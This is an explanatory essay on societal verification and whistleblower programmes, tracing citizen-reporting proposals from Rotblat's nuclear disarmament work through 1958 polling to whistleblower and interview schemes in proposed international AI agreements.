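# Societal verification and whistleblower reporting across political regimes

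## What insiders can add to treaty verification

Societal verification means monitoring a treaty through reports from citizens and employees rather than through instruments or inspectors. Writers on disarmament developed the idea in the 1950s while looking for ways to catch governments that hid nuclear weapons. Its best-known champion was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear war. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he proposed that every citizen have a legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority.

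Researchers who study possible international agreements on artificial intelligence have since taken up a narrower version, focused on whistleblower programmes for the people who build AI models, chips and data centres. These agreements would limit or halt the most powerful AI development, and rival governments would need to believe that both sides were complying. Some governments punish whistleblowers far more harshly than others do, which is an old difficulty for any scheme that relies on them.

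### The purpose of verification

States accept limits on their own weapons or technology more readily when they can tell whether their rivals keep to the same limits. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that a state that restrains its AI development alone could fall behind strategically and would still face the dangers of AI systems built by less careful states. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on its verifiability, the extent to which states can determine whether others comply.

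The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) distinguishes monitoring from verification, which people often confuse. Monitoring gathers facts, such as satellite images, soil samples or inspectors' measurements. Verification is the political judgement that follows, when governments settle what the treaty requires, weigh the evidence and decide whether the other party has complied. An insider's report is part of monitoring, and somebody still has to check it because it may be mistaken or malicious. But it can start an inquiry that would otherwise never begin, and Rotblat thought a few genuine reports would be enough to do so.

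Monitoring must be more effective when an undetected breach could do more damage. Rotblat considered 90 to 95 per cent effectiveness generally acceptable for non-nuclear weapons. For a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, he wanted the error close to zero because a state with even a few hidden bombs could blackmail the rest, and he doubted that technology alone would ever achieve this. For AI, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call for reliable warning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage.

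### Declared and undeclared activity

Much treaty monitoring starts from a declaration in which a state lists its facilities, materials or weapons. Inspectors check the list and can ask whether it is correct and whether it is complete.

Checking that a state's declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, compares checking correctness to a bank audit in *Verification and other safeguards activities*. Inspectors check the plant's books against what the state has reported, then confirm that the material is physically there. They have no such books for material that a state has kept hidden. Until 1991 the agency concentrated in practice on declared material at declared sites, but the discovery that year of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq showed that this was not enough. *Negotiating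 Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the model protocol approved in 1997 in response, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It also recounts the unusually favourable case of South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons voluntarily and let inspectors go anywhere at any time to reconstruct what it had done.

The gap has narrowed but not closed. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 2024 in 75 of the states with the stronger protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 other states with the same protocol in force, it could conclude this only about declared material.

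Baker and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. They consider large-scale use of compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. By large-scale they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. For declared activity, a verifier has to establish that developers trained and ran their models as they said they did, and that the models, data and code comply with the rules. For undeclared activity, the verifier has to rule out both secret work inside known data centres and the existence of undeclared data centres.

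A violator needs only one route past these checks and will look for the easiest. Suppose a verification regime would catch a false declaration 95 times in 100 but a hidden data centre only 30 times in 100. A government bent on cheating would build the hidden data centre, and the regime would have only a 30 per cent chance of catching it, however good the audits were.

### Inspectors, satellites, spies and chips

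Treaty inspectors may make routine visits to declared sites, arrive at short notice, or watch a factory permanently to count what leaves it. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections at places where nothing forbidden should be. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand one at any facility in any member state, which has no right to refuse, and that no party has ever done so. A party also needs some reason to suspect a particular place before demanding a challenge inspection.

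National technical means are a state's own tools for watching another from a distance, chiefly satellites, radar and sensors that detect earth tremors or airborne particles. The United States and the Soviet Union verified the partial test ban of 1963 and the missile agreements of 1972 using only these tools. Treaty parties commonly promise not to interfere with each other's tools, and a draft treaty on superintelligence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows that promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Infrared images could reveal a large data centre by its heat, but Wasil and colleagues note that a state could try to hide one by burying it, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or disguising it as a power plant.

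Intelligence agencies add evidence from recruited agents, intercepted messages, hacking and financial records, and they can collect it without the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. However, other countries struggle to check what an agency tells them.

Hardware monitoring means checking compliance through AI chips, devices attached to them, or records of where the chips are. A chip might log its own activity, a tap might copy the traffic between chips, or a meter might measure power use for comparison with the declared workload. Much of this technology still needs to be built or tested, and most of it works on chips whose location the verifier already knows.

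### A hidden data centre

A government might sign a limit on AI training and then secretly build a data centre holding 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a cluster would draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so the government could keep the site off the public grid. If it put the building underground, satellites might record the digging without showing what it was for.

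The people involved would be harder to hide. Contractors would know how much power and cooling they had installed, engineers would know what they were training, and accountants would see payments for chips that appeared in no register. Some would understand the whole project, and any of them could tell someone. Developers' lists of contributors to their models give a rough idea of how many people are involved. Baker and colleagues counted 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

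Hiding a project can increase the number of people who know about it. In an example from the same paper, a government that hid its data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there. Tampering with monitored chips can have the same effect. One hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people inside a chip manufacturer would ordinarily know of a change to an existing design, because the process requires several layers of approval. Insiders can therefore expose attempts to fool the instruments at a declared site, as well as the existence of a hidden one.

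A careful violator, however, would choose a small group, vet its members and watch them, and might physically prevent them from contacting a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Automation further reduces the number of people needed. The contributor lists date from 2023 and 2024, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues reply that some people would probably remain, including the project's leaders and the crews who build and repair the data centres.

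Small projects are a worse problem. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable, and a handful of friends could run one. Insiders can help most with detecting projects that need many people but are hidden well enough to evade instruments.

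### Five ways to disclose a secret

An engineer who reveals a hidden data centre may be doing a civic duty or committing a capital crime, depending on who receives the information, whether the law authorises the disclosure, and what the engineer risks by making it.

| Act | Who receives the information | Is it authorised? | What the person risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' reporting | An international authority | Yes, under the treaty and the national laws it requires | Nothing in law; ostracism or unofficial reprisal in practice |
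| Whistleblowing | An employer, a regulator or a treaty body; sometimes the public | Yes through an approved channel, otherwise no | Dismissal; prosecution as well if the channel is not approved |
| Leaking | Usually the press | No | Dismissal, prosecution, prison |
| Defection | Another government, after the person has left the country | No | Exile, and reprisals against relatives who stayed |
| Espionage | Another government, secretly, while the person stays in place | Not by the person's own state | A long prison sentence or execution |

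Whistleblowing and leaking can overlap. A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation, so an insider who gives a newspaper proof of a treaty breach is doing both. An engineer who accidentally reveals something under questioning is not a whistleblower, so Baker and colleagues count interviews as a separate method. They use the term "personnel-based verification" to cover whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

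National law can also change which row of the table an act belongs in. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concluded in 2014 that most countries would treat a citizen's report on sensitive security matters to a treaty partner or an international organisation as espionage or treason. Rotblat wanted treaties to make such reporting a duty. As examples of what happens to people who put humanity above national law, he cited the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was sent into internal exile; the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu, who was imprisoned; and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were executed in the United States. But Sakharov's offence was open dissent, Vanunu leaked to a British newspaper, and an American court convicted the Rosenbergs of conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union. A treaty that protected reports to an international authority would not obviously have covered any of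 them.

"Societal verification" has acquired a second meaning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative redefined it as governments' and international bodies' use of information that the public already generates, such as social media posts and outside experts' readings of commercial satellite images. This definition expressly excludes turning citizens into whistleblowers. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the analysts who do this work outside government are mostly in the United States and Western Europe. They can study a closed country from abroad without anyone inside it taking a risk, whereas Rotblat's version depends on someone inside taking that risk.

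### Whose violation, and in what kind of state

How a government treats an insider's report depends largely on who ordered the breach. In a state-directed violation, a government orders or approves the forbidden work. In a firm-level violation, a company breaks its own government's rules, so the government has good reason to want the breach reported. The United States can treat the two kinds of report very differently. Wasil and colleagues describe three whistleblowers who shared $83 million in awards after revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. But under the espionage statute that the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes, an American who passes national defence information to someone not entitled to it, with reason to believe that it could injure the country, faces up to ten years in prison.

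Scher's list of likely violators reflects the same distinction. It includes covert national projects, established AI companies that generally obey the law, and rogue researchers with few resources. A reporting hotline helps a compliant government police the companies and rogue researchers, but it has to work despite the government when the violator is a covert national project. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the government is involved. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a host government's failure to report a breach on its territory as a sign of complicity, since it should normally notice the breach before foreign verifiers do. Employees may not know whether the government is involved either. An engineer whose manager says to leave a training run out of the company's records may not know whether a ministry approved it, and so cannot know whether reporting it to the authorities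 will lead to a reward or an arrest.

The danger of guessing wrong depends on the country. "Open state" and "closed state" are shorthand for the two ends of a scale, set by how free the press, the courts and travel are and how harshly the state punishes disclosure. Most countries fall in between, and the same country can treat people who expose fraud generously and people who expose military secrets harshly. Democracies also prosecute leakers. Differences in openness between the parties can cause problems for a treaty. If insiders are likely to reveal one state's violations but not the other's, transparency is one-sided, and the more exposed state may conclude that the treaty is a bad deal.

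### Three positions

Rotblat held that a legal duty to report, written into the treaty and into every party's national law, can work everywhere, even under a dictatorship. Baker et al., Wasil et al. and Scher treat reporting as one useful layer among several. Sceptics hold that reporting exposes violations only in open societies, because no treaty can protect insiders when their own government is violating it and controls the police and the courts.

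Part of this disagreement is factual. It concerns how often people in closed states have revealed secret programmes, whether a law passed to satisfy a treaty would change how the security services behave, and whether asylum or money could outweigh the danger to insiders and their families. It also concerns how many people a covert AI programme would need, and whether hardware monitoring could make up for a lack of insider reports from one side.

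The rest of the disagreement is about what to compare. Rotblat and the AI researchers mostly compare a treaty that includes reporting with the same treaty without it, and by that measure even a small added chance of catching a closed state is a gain. Sceptics compare one party's exposure with the other's. A reporting scheme that raises the chance of detection in both countries could still make the more open one unwilling to sign if it widens the gap between them.

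## The proposal that citizens report violations, from 1956 to the present

Rotblat took the idea of a legal duty to report from writers who had developed it more than thirty years earlier. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, the physicist Leo Szilard argued as early as 1946 that the public could help monitor nuclear weapons. Rotblat credited the specific idea of citizen reporting to Lewis Bohn, whose RAND memorandum dates from 1956, and to Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University who edited a book on inspection in 1958.

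### Looking for violations in people

A government that hides a weapon from inspectors cannot hide it from the people who build, move and guard it. Early proposals therefore called for inspectors to look for violations "in people, not in places", as RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) put it. The proposals treated this as a supplement to physical inspection that would suit almost any treaty. Inspectors need different instruments to find a missile factory and a germ laboratory, but both have staff who know what goes on there.

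In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) argued that a secret missile programme would involve so many people that "defection by even one man from a clandestine effort would reveal its existence". He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries. At roughly 400,000 hours of labour per missile, building that many would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, spread across almost every skilled trade.

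Under his plan, the treaty would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would be guaranteed airtime and newspaper space to tell them what to look for: unusually precise machining, certain kinds of accident, and military components made in university workshops. Citizens would report by post. Inspectors would constantly mail test letters to their own office from all over the country to find out whether anyone was opening or withholding the mail. The inspectorate would automatically protect people who reported, perhaps with temporary security where they lived or help moving abroad.

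The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted the duty as a treaty article in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a revised UN Charter. Under the article, which Rotblat quotes, anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report all such information" to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum. No nation could penalise informants, directly or indirectly.

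Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of one million dollars in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a work of fiction. The accused government would pay it and get the money back if the information proved wrong.

Bohn also wanted to make reporting compulsory. In his 1961 version, every party would make it a crime to break the agreement or to withhold knowledge of a violation from the international agency. Governments would have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would be a major violation. The publicity requirement is useful because foreign inspectors can easily see whether a government is advertising the law, even when they cannot find a hidden bomb. It is harder for them to see what the police do to people who obey it.

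These schemes were part of the campaign for "general and complete disarmament", which reached the UN agenda in 1959, and they faded with it. Bansak (2012), in a short history of the idea, attributes the decline to the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which gave governments another way to check for violations. American fears of spying also played a part. A few papers still appeared, including B. M. Portnoy's 1971 article in the *Cornell International Law Journal*, which re-evaluated "inspection by the people" and made a new proposal.

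### Rotblat's argument

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Rotblat called citizens' reporting "an idea whose time has come". He narrowed the proposal from general disarmament to a single treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He also assumed that the governments signing the treaty would already trust one another enough to negotiate it, and that the United Nations would have the means to enforce it.

He accepted that instruments and inspectors could verify cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals. He thought they would be inadequate only for verifying complete elimination, and for that he also wanted citizens to report violations.

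He thought they could because a secret nuclear arsenal needs complex facilities and many people with specialised skills, whether a government is building the weapons or only keeping them. A government planning to cheat would therefore risk being exposed by its own citizens well before it gained anything. He expected people to be more willing to report nuclear weapons than other kinds because they associate nuclear war with the end of civilisation.

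Some of the best evidence against this step comes from Melman's own book. He asked three teams of civilians to plan ways to evade an inspection system. They found secret production very difficult, but one team concluded that a government would do best to hide weapons while disarmament was still being phased in, and Melman agreed. As few as six men could operate some of the weapons systems that this team described. Melman also noted that many American workers already made parts without knowing what they were for. The argument from numbers applies strongly to a new production line but much less to a cache of old bombs, which is one of the dangers that made Rotblat look beyond technology.

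The next step was to write the duty to report into national law, so that a citizen who reported a secret weapon would be obeying the law instead of committing treason. In *A Nuclear Weapon Free World*, a pamphlet for trade unionists, Rotblat added that national legislation should guarantee protection for whistleblowers. To those who saw this as an attack on sovereignty, he replied that every treaty gives up some sovereignty, and that even the British House of Commons had accepted the precedence of European Community law. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for a treaty that dictates domestic law, since it requires each party to pass criminal laws against private violations, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out. But governments give up very little by banning private nerve gas, whereas legalising the disclosure of their military secrets would deprive them of one of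 their main means of keeping those secrets.

Under Rotblat's proposal, only a few genuine reports were needed to start an investigation, so false ones were a serious worry. Hoaxers might swamp the authority with false reports, or a government planning to cheat might do so to discredit it. He proposed that the authority disregard anonymous reports, check the good faith of everyone who came forward, and perhaps penalise people who lied.

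The rule against anonymity protects the authority but puts the people it depends on at risk. An engineer in a police state would have to sign the accusation before anyone would read it. Rotblat did not say whether the authority would keep the name from the accused government, which would matter most to the engineer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative later urged governments to explore ways of keeping people who report violations anonymous, while conceding that anonymity and validation are not always compatible. A report containing coordinates or photographs that inspectors can check might not need a name.

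Rotblat differed from his predecessors on monetary rewards, which he thought might occasionally help but could encourage false reports. He preferred people to act from "deeply felt moral obligation". This led to the most ambitious part of his argument, a new "loyalty to mankind". He reasoned that people already belong to families, professions and nations, and let the larger group take precedence because it offers its members greater security. Because nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, he argued, loyalty to the species should now come first. He thought scientists were closest to feeling this loyalty because their work already crosses borders, and that education could spread it to everyone else.

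That reasoning has a gap, because mankind, unlike a nation, cannot protect people who are loyal to it or imprison those who are not. Rotblat's answer was a stronger United Nations, so this part of the case depends on his assumptions about the political climate. History also gives some reason for doubt. Melman observed that large numbers of people had taken part in earlier, successful clandestine arms production. He cited Weimar Germany and Palestine, where those in charge could draw on the strong convictions of much of the population.

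### Scientists as watchdogs

Besides relying on individual consciences, Rotblat wanted scientists and engineers to set up organisations to watch for violations. They would keep a register of people with relevant skills and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for university projects with no convincing purpose, projects that hired more young scientists than they seemed to need, and bulk purchases of particular equipment. He expected the abolition treaty to close or convert weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California and Chelyabinsk in Russia. Once science had no legitimate secrecy, a researcher who stopped publishing would be conspicuous.

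Colleagues outside a secret project can notice the gap it leaves, so the scheme does not require anyone inside to betray it. But it needs independent professional bodies, and a state that controls its universities can forbid the register or supply false entries. Rotblat was confident that such measures would expose secret work in open democracies. For other countries, he relied on closer attention from inspectors and on his belief that they too had many scientists with a social conscience.

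### What people told pollsters in 1958

Rotblat's evidence that people would report on their own governments was a poll that William Evan, a Columbia sociologist, designed for Melman's book. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries in March 1958, and the newspaper Yomiuri did so in Japan.

Interviewers asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would use regular inspections to make sure no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles. They then asked whether each person should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them. Finally, they asked whether respondents would go to the organisation's local office if they knew someone in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

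| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection (%) | Favour a duty to report (%) | Would report personally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal. It did in most countries, but among Americans it rose. Americans who explained their answers often said that the Russians would not keep to an inspection agreement, but that a citizen should obey a law requiring reports. This gives some support to Rotblat's belief that a legal duty would change what people are willing to do. Even among 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that Evan chose for its patriotism, 59 per cent said they would report. In all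 six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were also more willing to report, which fits Rotblat's expectation that fear of catastrophe would encourage reports.

Rotblat most emphasized the result for scientists and engineers, of whom 84 per cent said they would report, against 69 per cent of everyone else. He called the difference significant and the group the key one for citizens' reporting. But only 51 of the 3,629 respondents were scientists or engineers, so the 84 per cent represents about 43 people. Evan also pooled the six countries for this comparison. Americans were far more willing than the British to say they would report, so a group with a larger share of Americans would score higher regardless of occupation. The gap may be real, but the poll included too few scientists and engineers to show how much of it comes from their profession.

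The larger difficulty is that respondents risked nothing by saying yes. Evan warned that people probably had no strong opinions on a question so new and hypothetical, and that their answers might not predict what they would do. Melman replied that even half the stated support would be a massive obstacle to secret weapons work. That is a fair point about a cross-section of the public, but the staff of a covert programme that vets its employees would not be representative of the public.

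The wording also made it easier to agree. Interviewers asked about "someone" who was secretly making weapons, so respondents could picture a criminal gang or a foreign agent. Interviewers did not ask whether respondents would risk prison to report their own government to an organisation run by foreigners.

All six countries were democracies. Evan regretted that he could not poll people in the Soviet Union and its allies. Melman doubted that a poll there would mean much, because interpreting one, he wrote, means assuming that people can criticise the government without fearing serious reprisals. Rotblat suggested repeating the survey and including former Soviet countries and states with nuclear ambitions. The poll shows that the principle was popular where people could safely agree with it, but provides no evidence about the places where reporting would be most dangerous.

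### Would an Iraqi have reported?

Rotblat addressed the general view that citizens' reporting would fail under a dictatorship by considering Iraq under Saddam Hussein. He imagined a future in which nearly every country had accepted the abolition treaty and its reporting law. If Iraq refused to join, other states would take this as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons and respond with sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, where citizens could report violations more easily.

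Threatening a state that refuses to join works only if other states are willing to carry out the threat. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and all three built nuclear weapons, yet none faced the degree of isolation Rotblat had in mind. A reporting law also gives governments a respectable reason to stay out. They could say that they object to foreigners recruiting informants and have no interest in bombs, and other states might struggle to tell whether this was true.

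A state determined to cheat is more likely to join in bad faith. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections while running the clandestine programme that came to light in 1991. If there had been monitoring offices in Baghdad, an engineer there could have approached foreign officials without leaving the country. Melman had also hoped that the mere presence of inspectors might make people in the Soviet sphere more willing to help.

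But the police can watch an office door. Melman's test letters might reveal that somebody was opening the post, but they would not stop an officer from noting who had sent it. If a report did get through and inspectors arrived at the secret site, the government would know that somebody had talked. It could then question everyone who knew about the site, even if the monitoring office had kept the report completely confidential.

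The law would forbid punishing an engineer for reporting, but a security service could evade it by charging the engineer with theft or having his brother dismissed from his job. Clark and Sohn foresaw such tactics and banned indirect penalties, but somebody would still have to prove, in courts that the accused government controls, that the punishment was for the report. Existing law may also conflict with the proposal. Russia's 2012 definition of treason, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes, covers assistance to an "international organization" directed at harming Russia's security. Under Rotblat's scheme, Russia would have to change that law. The people who enforce it would also have to change their habits, which outsiders could not easily confirm.

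Even an unenforced law would have some value. Other parties could check whether a government had passed and publicised it, as Bohn wanted, and treat failure to do so as a warning. If an informant disappeared, the international authority would have a legal ground for demanding to see them. These benefits depend on outsiders who are present and prepared to act, and none of them stops an arrest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concluded that fear of reprisal, more than loyalty, may be the greatest obstacle to reporting in less democratic countries. If so, Rotblat's education in loyalty to mankind would address the wrong problem there.

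Melman had written more bluntly that a government that routinely terrorised its people could keep a weapons programme secret even if they resented it, and that unless the Soviet system changed, verification there would depend almost entirely on the inspectors. Even Rotblat, who claimed that reporting can work everywhere, asked for "much more vigilance by the inspectorate" in non-democratic countries. His claim is therefore defensible only in the modest form that a few brave people may come forward anywhere, and that a monitoring office would make it easier for them. The Iraqis best known for revealing their country's weapons work did so after escaping abroad, not by using a legal right at home.

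### From informants to open sources

Campaigners continued to promote the legal proposal through the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that non-governmental lawyers, scientists and physicians first published in 1997. Its backers wanted countries to pass laws protecting whistleblowers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in 2014 that such laws would have to exclude anyone who disclosed classified information, because governments have a legitimate interest in keeping military secrets and any attempt to undercut that interest would fail.

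That exception would exclude most of the people Rotblat was counting on, since those who know about a secret bomb programme usually know because the state has cleared them. It would also be hard to apply in the many countries that have no clear category of people with security clearances, and if carelessly drafted, it could silence former officials who now work for research groups. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is probably right about what governments would sign, but a reporting law with that exception would do little to expose a violation directed by the state.

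In 2012 Rose Gottemoeller, the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, revived the term "societal verification" for a less threatening way to involve the public, through smartphones and social media. She imagined that a network of phones and tablets could detect the tremor from an illegal nuclear test, and that a government might invite its citizens to use their phones to help prove that it was hiding no missiles in the woods. Bansak quotes her prediction that phone sensors "would allow citizens to contribute to detecting potential treaty violations", along with her warning about technical, legal and political barriers. She recognised that citizens could do only as much as their country's freedoms allowed.

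Bansak still included formal reporting and whistleblowing systems alongside the new tools, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative left them out when it redefined societal verification two years later. The Initiative distinguished observing, in which analysts gather existing material, from mobilising, in which a government or organisation asks people to produce more. It was concerned even about mobilising, because some states might regard a volunteer with a phone as a spy.

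The tools for observing had been accumulating for decades. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* traces the practice to researchers who challenged official secrecy in the 1980s, notably the Natural Resources Defense Council, which began publishing a series of reference books on nuclear arsenals in 1984. Companies began selling satellite images in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the United States released spy photographs from the 1960s and 1970s. These images let independent analysts examine a foreign missile site without a contact there.

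Analysts can find out different things when they work without insiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that analysts drew reliable new information about missile vehicles from Chinese social media posts. It also warns against using such material without the skills to check it, citing a study that estimated China had as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. Satellite images show buildings and vehicles, but they reveal much less about the calculations a small group of researchers does indoors.

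*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, which came out of a 2023 workshop, observes that analysts tend to study countries that already worry the United States and its allies. Open-source analysis, as now practised, therefore tends to direct suspicion at Washington's adversaries, whereas insider reporting threatens open states more. A treaty that used both would not necessarily balance these effects, because a photograph of a roof in one country is a poor substitute for an engineer's testimony from another.

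### The ban treaty of 2017

A UN working group that helped to prepare negotiations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons listed citizen reporting among possible verification measures. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) then returned to the original proposal in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, calling for a "Rotblat clause". It would require every party to pass laws obliging all citizens to report possible prohibited activities and protecting those who did. They thought insiders would be especially valuable for exposing weapons research, which may leave little for an inspector to measure.

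Mian and colleagues acknowledged that few individuals had ever exposed nuclear weapons work. Their leading example was Mordechai Vanunu, who spent 18 years in prison. At his trial he argued that he had acted to force Israel to admit it had nuclear weapons and open them to inspection, so that it could disarm. His case shows that a single technician can reveal a great deal about a secret programme, and that a democracy may imprison someone for doing so. It is weaker evidence of what a Rotblat clause would have achieved, because Israel would first have had to join the treaty.

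The negotiators did not agree to the clause. The treaty they adopted in July 2017, in force since 2021, requires parties to prevent and punish forbidden activity by people under their jurisdiction, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It neither obliges those people to report violations nor protects them if they do. Rotblat had suggested testing the idea by putting a reporting clause into every future treaty, but no major arms control treaty in force contains one.

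## Whistleblower programmes in proposed AI agreements

Researchers who design AI agreements have revived citizen reporting in a narrower form. They would protect people who know about AI projects and encourage them to report, rather than require the whole population to do so. They expect this reporting to be used alongside other kinds of verification.

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed proposal. They describe six layers of verification, which are largely separate ways to check whether a state is complying. Three use hardware monitoring, and three are personnel-based: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They intend each layer, once fully developed, to verify compliance on its own, so that a violator would have to defeat all six.

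Proposed AI agreements include whistleblower programmes partly because governments could start using them soon, whereas much of the verification hardware needs years of research. Whistleblowers might also notice violations that the hardware would miss. If a state learned to train a powerful model on thousands of scattered consumer devices, monitors on specialised AI chips would not detect it, but the scheme would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might report it.

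Harack and colleagues explain why layering checks helps. A violator with a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another has a 1 per cent chance (0.20 × 0.05) of getting past both. This holds only if the checks fail independently, and whistleblower programmes and interviews probably do not. Employees who are too loyal to report a violation are also likely to lie about it to a foreign inspector. If each method missed a violation half the time, independent methods would both miss it 25 per cent of the time. But if the same loyalty defeated both, they would both miss it 50 per cent of the time, and the interviews would add nothing. Foreign spies would also struggle to recruit from such a team. The three personnel-based layers are therefore probably less effective than three independent ones.

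### A visit to the verifier's office

An engineer who wants to report a violation needs a safe way to reach the verifier. Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, does not help if the state has tampered with the engineer's computer or has a camera pointing at the keyboard. Baker and colleagues therefore propose in-person meetings in a building that the verifier physically secures, perhaps near the employer's offices.

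Anyone who visited the verifier's interviewers voluntarily would attract suspicion, so the treaty would require the host state to send relevant employees to them periodically. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a guard outside could not tell who had talked. If 1,000 employees each made four one-hour visits a year, the verifier would need only two or three full-time interviewers. But some companies in the AI supply chain, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC, have around 100,000 employees, and Baker and colleagues would invite only the most relevant ones.

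The host state might leave inconvenient people off the list or send impostors. Verifiers could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether a supposed chip engineer understands chips, and check whether the number of names is plausible for the work. Members of the group could also reveal the deception. These checks work best at companies verifiers already know about, and would do little to identify someone who had moved to a secret site years earlier and stopped publishing.

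Many employees would not know whether their employer was breaking the treaty, so the visit would let them compare the employer's declarations with their own experience. The host state would load material such as training code and records of computing use onto an ordinary personal computer, and employees would read the parts about their own work. A representative from each side would be in the room, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. The verifier could take away a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files, to check that the employer had declared the same things elsewhere. An engineer who had used 8,000 chips for a training run might find that the declaration listed 2,000, and could report the mismatch without knowing why it existed.

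The two governments would agree in advance what verifiers could ask and what employees could disclose. Employees could describe a violation in general terms and add any information that would help investigators, but could not hand over models, data or code. If verifiers pressed for trade secrets, employees could report this to their own government. Baker and colleagues think these limits might make the programme acceptable to governments that would never consent to espionage.

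They list the people who might know about each kind of violation:

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False declarations about AI development or use | Researchers and engineers on the declared project; officials and managers who ordered or coordinated the deception; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on permitted work altered to hide it; officials and managers; specialists who fooled the equipment; staff who run the data centre |
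| An undeclared data centre | All of these kinds of people, plus builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and staff in finance, purchasing and legal departments |

An undeclared data centre involves the widest range of people, and some of them, such as outside suppliers, may feel little loyalty to the project. But a verifier that did not know about the site would have no particular reason to invite an electrician who worked there. To reach such people, the programme would have to extend the visits to construction and supply companies generally, or add another channel that anyone could use.

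Specialists in hardware security may be easier to find, and a state might need them to defeat monitoring devices. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report.

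Baker and colleagues call the programme's effectiveness unclear even with these visits, because a government might divide up the work and select its staff so carefully that everyone who understood the violation would lie. The visits work well against a state that blocks messages, but much less well when the staff it has chosen do not want to send any.

### The whistleblower clause in a draft treaty

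The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted treaty language on whistleblowing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate verification.

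The whistleblower clause covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information. It also covers relatives and close associates who help the whistleblower or are in danger because of the report. Whistleblowers must act in good faith and provide credible information. They could report hidden chips, prohibited research, false declarations or any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

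Governments would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution, threats and restrictions on movement. Employers could not use non-disclosure agreements to stop protected reports. Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had considered an exception for classified information necessary for nuclear whistleblowers, but the clause has none, so on paper it protects the people most likely to know about a state-directed violation.

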